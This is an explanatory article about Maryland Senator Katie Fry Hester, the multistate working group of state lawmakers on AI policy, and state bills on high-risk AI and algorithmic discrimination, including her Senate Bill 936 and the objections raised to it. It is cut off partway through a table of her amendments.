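# Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester and the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

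## The working group and Hester's place in it

Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator from Maryland who served on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan forum in which lawmakers from most US states discussed how to regulate artificial intelligence. She represents District 9, in Howard and Montgomery counties, and took her seat in January 2019. She has a degree in agricultural and biological engineering from Cornell University. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Senator Katie Fry Hester*, she has been Senate chair of the legislature's joint committee on cybersecurity, information technology and biotechnology since 2019. Since 2023 she has also sat on a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

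James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired the working group. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, ran its meetings until February 2025. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI or data privacy, so state legislatures were writing their own. In 2023, at least 25 states had introduced AI legislation by August and 14 of them had passed some, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures cited in Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology*. Maroney wanted the states to agree on common definitions while most of the bills were still unwritten.

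### The vocabulary of the bills

In the bills from this period, a consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person's life, such as a decision about a job, a loan, housing or health care. A high-risk AI system makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in one, though the exact wording differs by state. The label depends on how the system is used, so a language model would normally count as high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts a company newsletter.

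What these bills cover depends on how a legislature defines "substantial factor". *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025), a critical essay on the bills, gives the example of an employer who filters résumés with ChatGPT. A person still makes the hire, but the software chooses which résumés that person reads. If a law covers only the final decision, a business can avoid it by having someone glance at the system's recommendation, a complaint advocates made about New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools. Ball argued that a broad definition might cover even a job advertisement on social media, because the platform's algorithm picks who sees it.

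Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful different treatment or impact, based on a protected trait such as race, sex or age, that results from using an AI system. Colorado's 2024 law, which Rogers (2025) called the template for this kind of regulation, defines it similarly. Including impact covers cases where a system disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Maroney's example was a Lehigh University study of language models and mortgage applications, in which Black applicants were more likely to be refused than white applicants with identical finances.

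The bills also divide responsibility between developers, which make or substantially change AI systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. For example, a firm that sells résumé-screening software is a developer, and a hospital that buys it to hire nurses is a deployer. Developers typically must use reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible firm would take against known or foreseeable harm, and must give deployers the documentation they need. Deployers typically must write an impact assessment, which reviews the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum staff, in slides for an NCSL audience, described this split as a usual feature of state proposals. The forum also found that the proposals commonly gave people rights to notice, explanation and correction, and to appeal an automated decision or opt out of it.

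### From privacy bills to an AI group

In a December 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), the members dated their cooperation to 2022, before there was a formal group. The IAPP is a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. Maroney was then working on Connecticut's data privacy act, which passed in 2022, and had begun talking with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator working on Colorado's. Maroney told a conference audience that legislators in different states easily end up in their own "state silo", IAPP (2023) reported. He wanted to learn from other states' expertise and tactics, including how a bill had passed and whether the companies it covered could comply with it.

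Maroney first described his plans for an AI group in May 2023 to Pluribus News, an outlet that covers state legislatures. The effort became public that August at the NCSL's summit in Indianapolis. Axios listed Maroney, of Connecticut, and lawmakers from Colorado, California, Texas, Florida and Minnesota as members, but did not mention anyone from Maryland. By then, Rodriguez was telling reporters that the lawmakers did not want to overregulate AI, because they could not keep up with the technology.

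The group first met on September 14, 2023. More than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states had joined, according to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* (2023), and the opening session was an introduction to AI, generative AI and their uses. Maroney planned at least four or five more online meetings, one every other week. Later that year, he said the group included about 100 lawmakers and staff. Many members had no background in technology, he said, and relied on colleagues who did, including a former Microsoft employee.

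Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reported that by October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. FPF formally announced the group that month and gave it a web page. The membership figure is hard to check because any state legislator or state-level public official could join, as could their staff, and FPF published only the names of the steering committee. Beyond those names, the best public evidence of who took part is the list of lawmakers who signed the December letter, which includes Hester.

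### Rules and steering committee

Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed ones, which only lawmakers and their staff attended. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reports that the working group asked it in late January 2025 to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills then under consideration (EPIC, 2025). Kara Williams, a law fellow at EPIC, urged the lawmakers to write broad definitions without loopholes and to let individuals sue. The sessions thus went well beyond general education about AI to include advice on specific bills that some members had written.

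All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants use what they hear provided they do not reveal who said it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes a stricter practice in which no one was to share details of the conversations outside the room, even with other FPF staff. FPF's corporate members had no contact with the group unless the steering committee invited one of them as an expert.

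FPF helped find speakers, while the steering committee chose the topics and set the agenda. Besides AI, the topics included data privacy, enforcement, workforce training and intimate images shared without consent. The group did not endorse model legislation. Members could file bills or publish drafts on their own initiative, but a member's draft did not imply approval by the other members, the committee or FPF. The December letter repeated that disclaimer in the same paragraph that promised draft models for the 2025 sessions. The working group therefore has no bill of its own, although several members introduced similar bills.

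The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed eleven people on the steering committee. Seven were Democratic legislators:

- James Maroney of Connecticut, the chair
- Robert Rodriguez of Colorado
- Katie Fry Hester of Maryland
- Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota
- Kristen Gonzalez of New York
- Michelle Maldonado of Virginia

The committee had a clear Democratic majority. Its three Republicans were Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. Maureen Mahoney, a deputy director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, was the only member who was not a legislator.

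In written testimony to a Maryland Senate committee on February 27, 2025, supporting Senate Bill 936, her bill on high-risk AI, Hester said she had served on the steering committee "for the past two years" (Maryland General Assembly, *Testimony in Support of SB936*, 2025). That would date her service to February 2023, some months before Maroney announced his plans and before the first meeting. She may have been rounding or counting the looser cooperation that came first. She claimed only to have been a member of the committee. Pluribus News called Maroney a co-founder and credited him with leading the group's creation, and his own account of its beginnings features Rodriguez. None of these accounts describes Hester as a founder. The confidentiality rule has kept private what she argued for in the sessions and which topics she put on the agenda.

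### Why the Future of Privacy Forum left

FPF had left two days before Hester gave that testimony. A month earlier, on January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had publicly challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, to say what part the organization had played in promoting the state bills. Polonetsky replied that it was a "neutral facilitator", according to a news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

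Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, did not accept this. In his February 13 essay, he called FPF and its working group the proximate cause of the similar bills, including Hester's, then appearing across the country. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, and that the bills frequently used identical language. FPF staff had written supportive opinion pieces, and legislators had thanked them in public. Ball saw this as a channel for exporting European regulation to American statehouses, and he compared passages to show it. Virginia's bill exempted systems meant to "perform a narrow procedural task" and three other kinds of system, in wording very close to the European Union's AI Act. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the creation of the bills.

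In a second attack, Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, wrote for Fox News (2025) that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years under President Biden. He called FPF a government-funded nonprofit and accused it of drafting state bills that mirrored Biden's agenda, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI.

Polonetsky answered on February 25. He wrote that more than 90 percent of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF's) funding came from the private sector, and that its federal grants paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technologies. FPF had neither sought nor received grants for the working group or any other work on state legislation, he wrote, and it did not work to import European-style regulation. He also wrote that FPF had played no role in Capriglione's Texas bill, which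 Capriglione had developed with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Polonetsky nevertheless announced that FPF would withdraw from the working group, because he did not want misperceptions about it to spread to FPF's larger mission and nonpartisan role.

The two sides partly failed to address each other's arguments. Ball's parallel texts are good evidence that someone borrowed from the European law, but they do not show who. Legislators who had met for over a year to agree on common definitions would be expected to use common wording, whoever hosted the meetings. Ball also overstated the pattern on the committee. His list of states with similar bills, plus Colorado, where the law had already passed, covers the home states of six of the committee's ten legislators but omits Alaska, Florida and Minnesota.

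Polonetsky's word "neutral" is also open to question. In a 2024 report on state AI legislation, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) said that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" besides helping to convene the group. Maroney had joined the leadership council of FPF's Center for Artificial Intelligence that June, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). These facts show that FPF was closer to the legislation, and to the group's chair, than a host that only arranged speakers would be, though they don't show that it wrote anyone's bill. Lonsdale showed that FPF received federal grants but offered no evidence that the grants paid for the state work, which was the part Polonetsky denied.

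On April 7, 2025, after the withdrawal, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the US Senate Commerce Committee (2025), wrote to Polonetsky demanding the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the group and a list of its meetings since January 2024. He complained that FPF had refused to identify any members outside the steering committee. The Commerce Committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill. This contradicted Polonetsky, and Cruz cited no document to support it.

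### The group without a host

The lawmakers continued on their own for at least some months. In May 2025 Hester was asking Republicans who had signed the December letter to sign a new one opposing a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). On July 1, the day the US Senate dropped the moratorium, Hester, Capriglione and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, said members would meet the next day. Priestley said they would discuss the group's formal structure, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. It is unclear whether they agreed on one.

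Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum on September 26, 2025. Its design resembles the working group's, with invitation-only sessions, the Chatham House Rule, and a steering committee of state legislators to guide the choice of topics. The center's announcement, *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), presented it as a neutral place to learn about the technology and did not mention the working group or FPF. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* likewise described a new multistate group and a "fresh start". On this evidence, the forum is a separate body doing similar work, and there is not enough support for calling it the working group's successor. Kshirsagar named no legislators, so whether Hester participated is an open question.

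Other groups formed around the same time. Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger lawmakers, announced an AI task force in October 2025. In *Q&A*, Jenkins (2025) asked its co-chairs why they needed another body when a multistate group of lawmakers was already working on AI policy. He did not name that group, and by then the description fitted both Princeton's forum and Maroney's group. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, New York assemblymember Alex Bores founded "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat of nine Democratic lawmakers, none from Maryland.

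In early 2026, Hester still spoke of working with colleagues across the country. In an interview for Maryland Reporter's *A busy Senator, Katie Fry Hester, tackles energy, artificial intelligence*, she described a large bipartisan task force of state legislators on AI and cybersecurity as "half Republican and half Democrat". She was probably talking about the NCSL task force, whose title and subject fit that description better than the working group's. Her official biography, which the legislature updated in November 2026, includes the NCSL task force but not the working group.

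## The case for similar AI laws in different states

Members of the working group wanted states to agree on the terms of AI regulation before each wrote its own law. Maroney said in Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* that most of them had joined because they "don't have faith in the federal government to act quickly enough". In an open letter that the IAPP published on December 12, 2024, members noted that the last major federal data privacy law dated from 1998, before social media became part of daily life, and concerned children's use of the internet. They thought Congress would probably fail to act on AI too.

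The signers also argued that regulation would help AI spread, because adoption might stall without safeguards. They cited a Pew survey in which 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The survey is good evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show that distrust stops people from using AI, or that a state law would reduce that distrust.

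The argument for similar laws came from business. Maroney told Pluribus News that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from technology companies that they disliked a patchwork of state laws. *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes an earlier patchwork in privacy law, where Colorado and Virginia set competing standards in 2021. Maroney proposed that states agree early on definitions, so that each could still adapt the rest of its law to local needs.

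Definitions matter most here because they determine who has to comply. A company that sells hiring software in twenty states can classify its product once if all twenty define a high-risk system the same way. It can then write one set of documents for its customers, even if the penalties differ. If the definitions differ, its lawyers have to repeat the analysis in every state, and the same product may be high-risk in some and unregulated in others.

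Trade associations also supported similar AI laws across states. BSA, which represents software companies, counted nearly 700 state AI bills in 2024 and told Communications Daily that it would press for a harmonized approach. Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, made the same request to the working group on January 27, 2025, on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association. She asked for uniform definitions of "developer", "deployer", "high-risk AI system" and "consequential decision", and complained that some bills added new categories such as "distributor" and "integrator". Among the members, she greeted only Maroney and Hester by name, which suggests that Hester had a visible part in the session.

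But Abbate also wanted narrower definitions. For example, she asked the lawmakers to limit algorithmic discrimination to "measurable, demonstrable harm". Another trade group, NetChoice, objected to a Texas draft, arguing that companies already complied with existing laws against discrimination. Industry's dislike of a patchwork therefore didn't mean it would support whatever rule the states agreed on. Supporters of harmonization also seldom mentioned that a badly drafted definition does more damage if twenty states adopt it than if only one does.

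### The open letter of December 2024

Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed the letter. Four were from Maryland: Hester, her fellow senators Sara Love and Dawn Gile, and Delegate C.T. Wilson. All ten legislators on the steering committee signed except Fiona McFarland of Florida.

The signers said they believe that state AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

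This is less than several of them were proposing in the bills they sponsored. The letter warns of bias in general terms, but it mentions reasonable care and impact assessments only in a list of laws that states had already passed. Legislators from both parties could evidently agree on disclosure and human oversight, but the letter does not show that all 62 wanted a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

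The signers planned to release draft models by the start of January 2025 and to collect comments in online sessions. They seem to have roughly kept to that schedule, since Abbate commented in late January on "the model legislation" and a Connecticut variation of it, though she did not say who had written the model.

### How the common design works

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first state law to use the design that Maroney and his allies favored, and it became the model for later bills. It never took effect. To see how it would have worked, suppose that a large landlord in Denver buys software that scores rental applications.

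The software is high-risk if its score is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight areas where decisions can be consequential: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The decision must have a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets the service, or on its cost or terms. Refusing to rent someone an apartment because of the score could therefore count, and so could charging them a much higher rent.

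The Colorado act defines a substantial factor as AI-generated content that assists in the decision and could alter its outcome. The act applies even if the landlord's staff make the final choice. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a report by FPF staff, called the role that AI must play in a decision the most debated and difficult question for lawmakers. Some proposals covered any system that "facilitates" a decision, which industry feared would include spreadsheets and calculators. Others covered only a "controlling factor", which civil rights groups thought was too easy to evade. Neither side liked the compromise term, "substantial factor".

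The software company, as the developer, must tell the landlord which uses it can foresee and which it knows to be harmful. It must also summarize the training data, describe the system's limitations and explain how it tested for discrimination. These duties exist because a business that buys finished software usually can't see how it was built, and the developer often doesn't see how customers use it. If the company learns that the software has probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the state attorney general and the customers it knows of.

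The landlord, as deployer, has more duties. According to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer must have a risk management program, complete an impact assessment, and check every year that the system is not causing algorithmic discrimination. It must also publish a statement about the high-risk systems it uses and notify each applicant that one is involved. If it discovers discrimination, it too must report it to the attorney general within 90 days. Some small businesses are exempt from the program, the assessment and the public statement.

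A rejected applicant can correct wrong personal data, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name, and can appeal the decision. A person must review the appeal if that is technically feasible. The applicant cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general enforces it. The maximum penalty is usually $20,000 per violation.

A company that completes all these steps gets a rebuttable presumption that it met its duty of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. Shook, Hardy & Bacon found this a bit circular, since a company that has already complied with the law has little need for a presumption that it did. California legislators had considered a stricter model in Assembly Bill 2930, which would have barred the use of a tool once an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Rice and colleagues reported that industry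 preferred a duty of care, which takes circumstances into account, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

### What happened to the bills in 2025

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act on May 17, 2024, but said he had "reservations" about its effect on the industry. Supporters then needed other states to pass similar laws. By February 2025, such bills were pending in 10 states, according to *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

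Virginia came closest when its legislature passed House Bill 2094 that month, with the same division between developers and deployers, a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and notice to consumers. The bill was more lenient on business than Colorado's act. It covered only systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions, left out decisions about cost and terms, and set the ordinary maximum penalty at $1,000. However, it was stricter in having no exemption for small businesses. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it.

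Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's first bill, Senate Bill 2, in April 2024, but it died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. Maroney tried again in 2025, vowing to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill", but he added duties for "integrators", who build AI systems into other products, and for developers of general-purpose models. He also allowed appeals only when a decision had rested on inaccurate data. The Senate passed a much reduced version that focused on transparency, but it did not become law either.

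Colorado's act, Virginia's bill and Connecticut's 2025 draft all used the phrase "substantial factor", but each defined it differently. In the Denver landlord example, an employee might read the software's score, think about it and then decide. Colorado's act would have applied if the score helped in the decision and could have changed the result. Virginia's bill would not have applied, because it covered only decisions made without meaningful human consideration. Connecticut's draft would have applied only if the score altered the outcome. A company operating in all three states would still have needed three analyses, the expense that common definitions were supposed to remove.

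Texas moved furthest from the pattern. Capriglione's first draft, in late 2024, targeted algorithmic discrimination and covered many of the same areas of life as Connecticut's bill. He then rewrote it, and MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* lists an analysis of the March 2025 version titled "Private Sector Gets a Reprieve". The law Texas enacted that year, House Bill 149, dropped the broad framework for high-risk systems. It kept a strong role for the attorney general and some of the common design's legal protections for companies, including the presumption of reasonable care and a defense for a company that corrects a violation and follows a recognized risk framework.

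*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that no state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk AI in 2025. Legislatures preferred disclosure rules for particular uses, such as chatbots and health care. Gluck, Do and Rice worked for FPF, the group's former host, so they had no obvious reason to play down the design's success. The paper also found that Colorado's definitions remained "quietly influential". Utah and Montana, for example, used the ideas of high-risk systems and consequential decisions in narrower laws, and Arkansas and Kentucky followed a similar structure in bills on government use of AI. On this evidence, states borrowed Colorado's terms much more readily than its duties, and both Republican and Democratic states borrowed them.

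### Hester's claim and the laws of 2026

Hester was more optimistic. "We're all trying to pass the same type of bills," she told Maryland Reporter for a column in March 2026, adding that they all agreed AI needed regulation. She was discussing a task force that the column did not name, probably the one at the National Conference of State Legislatures. Her remark still has some bearing on the working group, because several legislators belonged to both groups and Maroney had been the task force's vice chair.

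Her phrase could describe many kinds of bills. The column describes AI bills of hers that would punish election deepfakes and identity fraud and promote the teaching of AI in schools, but none that concern high-risk systems.

On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act before any of its requirements took effect. The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Developers must still give deployers documentation, and deployers must still notify people and explain how the technology affected the outcome. People can still seek corrections and human review. The attorney general enforces the law but must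 usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Robert Rodriguez, the steering committee member who had sponsored the original act, also sponsored its replacement. He called the first act "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

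Connecticut finally passed an AI law, Senate Bill 5, on May 1, and Lamont signed it at the end of the month. It contains separate rules on matters such as AI companions, synthetic media and whistleblowers at AI companies. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment. A developer must give an employer the information it needs to comply. Before the system produces a result, the employer must tell applicants in writing that it is using the technology and for what purpose. These duties apply to systems deployed from October 2027. As the lawyers Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out, the act requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination" as such. It leaves discrimination to existing employment law, but says an employer cannot defend itself against a complaint by citing its use of an automated system.

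The Colorado and Connecticut laws both define the technology they cover as one that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate output such as predictions, rankings and scores. Both make coverage depend on whether that output "materially influences" a decision. A company that sells hiring software now faces fairly similar coverage tests and duties to inform in the two states. The rules differ much more for a seller of tenant-scoring software, because Colorado's law extends to housing and Connecticut's rules on automated decisions do not.

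The surviving provisions are also closer to the open letter than to the 2024 statute. The letter's signers had agreed on privacy, notice and human oversight. Colorado kept notice and human review, Connecticut kept notice, and both states tied their definitions to personal data. Connecticut had also amended its general privacy law in 2025 to address automated decisions with serious effects, much as the signers' first belief would suggest. None of the duties that legislators removed were among the letter's points of agreement.

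### How much the group caused

The best evidence of the group's influence concerns the first Colorado act. According to Byte Back, a legal blog on privacy, the group met seven times before the 2024 sessions, and Maroney and Rodriguez then coordinated their drafting. Rodriguez's bill, filed on April 10, 2024, largely tracked the Connecticut bill as it stood at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that Maroney had created the Connecticut bill with the group's help. So one member clearly drew on another's text. But the two senators were in contact before the group existed and might have shared a draft without it.

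The evidence for the 2025 bills is more general. MultiState wrote that the group's video calls had built a consensus around the core of the Colorado and Connecticut bills, and that members planned to introduce such bills in "at least a dozen or two states". Many legislators did so. The group thus influenced what legislators proposed, which is easier than influencing what a majority passes and a governor signs. By late 2024, every state except Indiana, Alabama and North Dakota had taken part in the group at some point, but only one had enacted the full design.

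The laws that states did pass have other documented origins. Capriglione developed the Texas bill with a conservative policy institute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes in Colorado's 2026 law after what Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes as mounting concern about overregulation. Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) credits the governor, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney with writing Connecticut's act together. Maroney may well have used what he learned from other states, but the law passed only after he reached terms with the governor, who had stopped his earlier bill.

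## Hester's Maryland bill and the objections from both sides

Senate Bill 936 is the clearest evidence that the working group's ideas reached Maryland. Hester introduced it in early 2025 with Dawn Gile and Sara Love, the two other Maryland senators who had signed the December letter. Nobody had introduced similar legislation in the state during the previous three years, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). Hester filed the letter with her testimony for the bill, as the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) shows. This links the bill to the group but does not show that the group wrote any of it.

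### What the bill required

The bill followed the common design, with separate duties for developers and deployers and a standard of reasonable care for both. *Consumer Protection* (Maryland General Assembly, 2025) defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or to be a substantial factor in one. Nine kinds of decision could qualify as consequential: those about employment, housing, education, health care, insurance, legal services, financial services, marital status, and release from prison or court supervision.

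The act would have taken effect in October 2025, with most duties starting on February 1, 2026. It would have exempted four kinds of task, such as a "narrow procedural task", and 17 kinds of technology, from spreadsheets to self-driving cars. It would also have exempted government bodies, insurers under state supervision, some uses of AI in health care, and chatbots that answered questions if their provider had a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content.

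The attorney general could demand documents, write regulations and sue. The maximum fine was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a willful one. Before suing, the attorney general had to consider whether the company could fix the problem, and could give it 45 days to do so. The attorney general's office thought it might need up to 11 new employees, costing as much as $1.4 million in the first year. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services was less sure, because the workload would depend on how many people complained.

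Consumers could also sue deployers, which Colorado's 2024 act did not allow. They first had to file a discrimination complaint with a government agency and wait 180 days, and they had to sue within two years of the alleged discrimination.

### An invented example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose a vendor sells a résumé-screening tool to a private warehouse company in Columbia, Maryland. The tool scores 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring résumés. The company rejects Dana, an applicant who scored low.

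If the bill had covered this case, the vendor would have had to give the employer a statement of the tool's intended uses and documentation of its limits, including how the vendor had tested the tool and checked its data for bias, and what risks of discrimination it could foresee. The employer would have needed this material to complete an impact assessment before using the tool. The employer would also have needed a risk management program.

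The employer would have owed Dana an explanation at two points. Before using the tool, it had to tell her that software would help make the decision, which personal characteristics the software measured, and how. It also had to link to a web page describing the tool's logic and the results of the latest impact assessment. After rejecting her, it had to give the main reasons, say how much the score contributed, and identify the data behind it. Dana could then correct mistakes and appeal to a human reviewer. If she suspected discrimination, she could eventually sue the employer, but only the attorney general could sue the vendor under the bill.

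However, Dana might have received none of this. The bill protected consumers, and its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". In *Testimony of Eric Null*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, Null (2025) concluded that this left out employees, contractors and job candidates. On that reading, the bill would have listed employment decisions as consequential without protecting anyone from them. A court might have interpreted the bill so that listing employment had some effect, but Dana would first have had to persuade it to do so.

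The vendor also had ways to avoid the bill's requirements. The definition of a developer covered systems provided "to consumers in the State", and this vendor sells to employers. It could also write in its manual that the tool was for use only under human supervision, and then argue that it had never specifically intended the tool to decide anything. Or it could call the scoring a "preparatory task", another of the four exempt kinds, because a recruiter reads the best résumés afterwards. But nobody read Dana's résumé, so the scoring alone decided the outcome.

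### Hester's testimony

In her written testimony of February 27, published by the Maryland General Assembly, Hester said that the bill as drafted "has loopholes" that would let industry avoid large parts of it. She asked the Senate Finance Committee to consider the amendments advocacy groups were proposing that day.

To explain the bill's origins, she cited her service on the steering committee and wrote that the working group had arranged discussions of AI consumer protection laws between legislative sessions. States were now introducing various models, she wrote. She listed Colorado and Virginia as having passed theirs, and Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Texas as still considering them. She wrote that her own bill most closely followed Virginia's.

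Hester gave two examples of harm to show why Maryland needed a law. Citing IEEE Spectrum, she wrote that Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, had falsely accused more than 34,000 people of fraud because it lacked human oversight, and that estimated damages approached $100 million. Citing Reuters, she wrote that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool after finding that it discriminated against women.

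Her original bill would probably have covered neither case. Michigan's system belonged to a state agency, and the bill exempted government bodies as well as antifraud technology that did not use facial recognition. Amazon's tool ranked job applicants, who had the same problem as Dana. The examples support regulating automated decisions in general, but they are poor evidence for the original bill.

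Maryland already had a law on its own agencies' use of AI. Senate Bill 818 of 2024 required the state's Department of Information Technology to write policies for high-risk AI, barred agencies from buying or deploying AI systems that did not comply, and required an inventory of high-risk systems. Hester presented her 2025 bill as building on that law. The new bill dealt with private companies, so a system like Michigan's would have fallen under the 2024 law.

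### The advocates' objections

Apart from Hester, only two people registered in favor of the bill without asking for changes, and neither testified. Thirteen witnesses wanted amendments and eight opposed the bill.

Advocates objected most to the definitions. EPIC's *(Maryland) S.B. 936* compared them with those in New York City's law on hiring tools, which also left companies room to decide whether the law applied to them. Researchers checked 391 employers there and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audit reports or notices. They thought the law's definitions were partly to blame. The public learned little from the law, but the count doesn't show how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered.

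Like Ball, EPIC traced the exemptions for narrow tasks to the European Union's AI Act. It argued that they made less sense in Maryland, which lacked Europe's strong privacy law and had structured its bill differently. An employer might call résumé screening a narrow procedural task, although hiring was one of the decisions the bill was meant to regulate.

Several groups also feared that companies would avoid the bill's requirements by assigning a person to approve whatever the software recommended. Consumer Reports' *SB 936* (2025) cited research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems even when they suspect a malfunction. The bill was stronger on this point than the critics allowed, because it treated an AI output as a substantial factor if it was either the main basis for a decision, with no meaningful human consideration, or "capable of altering the outcome". Dana's score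 would have met the second test whatever the recruiter did. That test also made Hester's bill broader than Virginia's, which did not apply where a person had given the decision meaningful thought. The reference to specific intent was the more serious gap, because a vendor controls what it says about its own intentions.

The advocates disagreed about the duty of reasonable care. EPIC and Consumer Reports wanted to delete it. They argued that civil rights law already forbids discrimination and does not excuse a company for having been careful. They added that a weaker standard for software might confuse juries and eventually affect how courts read the older laws. Null generally supported a duty on developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

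Consumer Reports also criticized a clause that presumed a system met the bill's requirements if it conformed to a risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework lets each organization decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a company could accept a high risk of bias and still conform.

The labor movement objected mainly to the exclusion of workers. In *Testimony of Crystal Weise*, written for the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Weise (2025) asked for the bill to cover decisions about pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal as well as hiring. She also wanted outside auditors with no ties to the developer or deployer in the previous five years to carry out the impact assessments. However, her proposed definition of a consumer referred to employees and might still have missed an applicant like Dana. Null's simpler definition would have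 covered any resident of the state.

### The case against the bill

The technology industry objected to how much the bill required of companies. In *SB 936 (Hester)* (2025), TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, called the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" vague and asked for a definition tied to existing discrimination law. It wanted to delete the requirement for a public description of a system's logic, arguing that the details would confuse consumers and expose trade secrets, and might help foreign adversaries. It also wanted to remove consumers' right to sue, which it said would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

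The complaint about vagueness is only partly convincing, because the bill's definition used the word "unlawful" and so depended on other law. TechNet had a stronger point about disclosure. The bill let developers withhold trade secrets but gave deployers no similar protection, even though deployers had to publish the description.

Some of TechNet's smaller edits would have significantly changed the bill's scope. It asked to change the "or" in the definition of a substantial factor to "and". A system would then have fallen outside the bill whenever a person gave its output meaningful consideration, as the advocates feared. Another edit would have widened the bill by defining a developer as anyone whose system was available for use in the state, which would have included Dana's vendor.

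TechNet called a study group the best first step for a state and said it would push for a single federal framework. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also registered as opponents, but the witness list doesn't include their reasons. The Maryland Tech Council asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

### Hester's amendments

Hester brought a substantial rewrite to the hearing. EPIC and Consumer Reports described these changes:

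| Original bill | With Hester's amendments |
|---|---|
| Covers systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions | Covers systems that make such decisions in practice or are a substantial factor in them |
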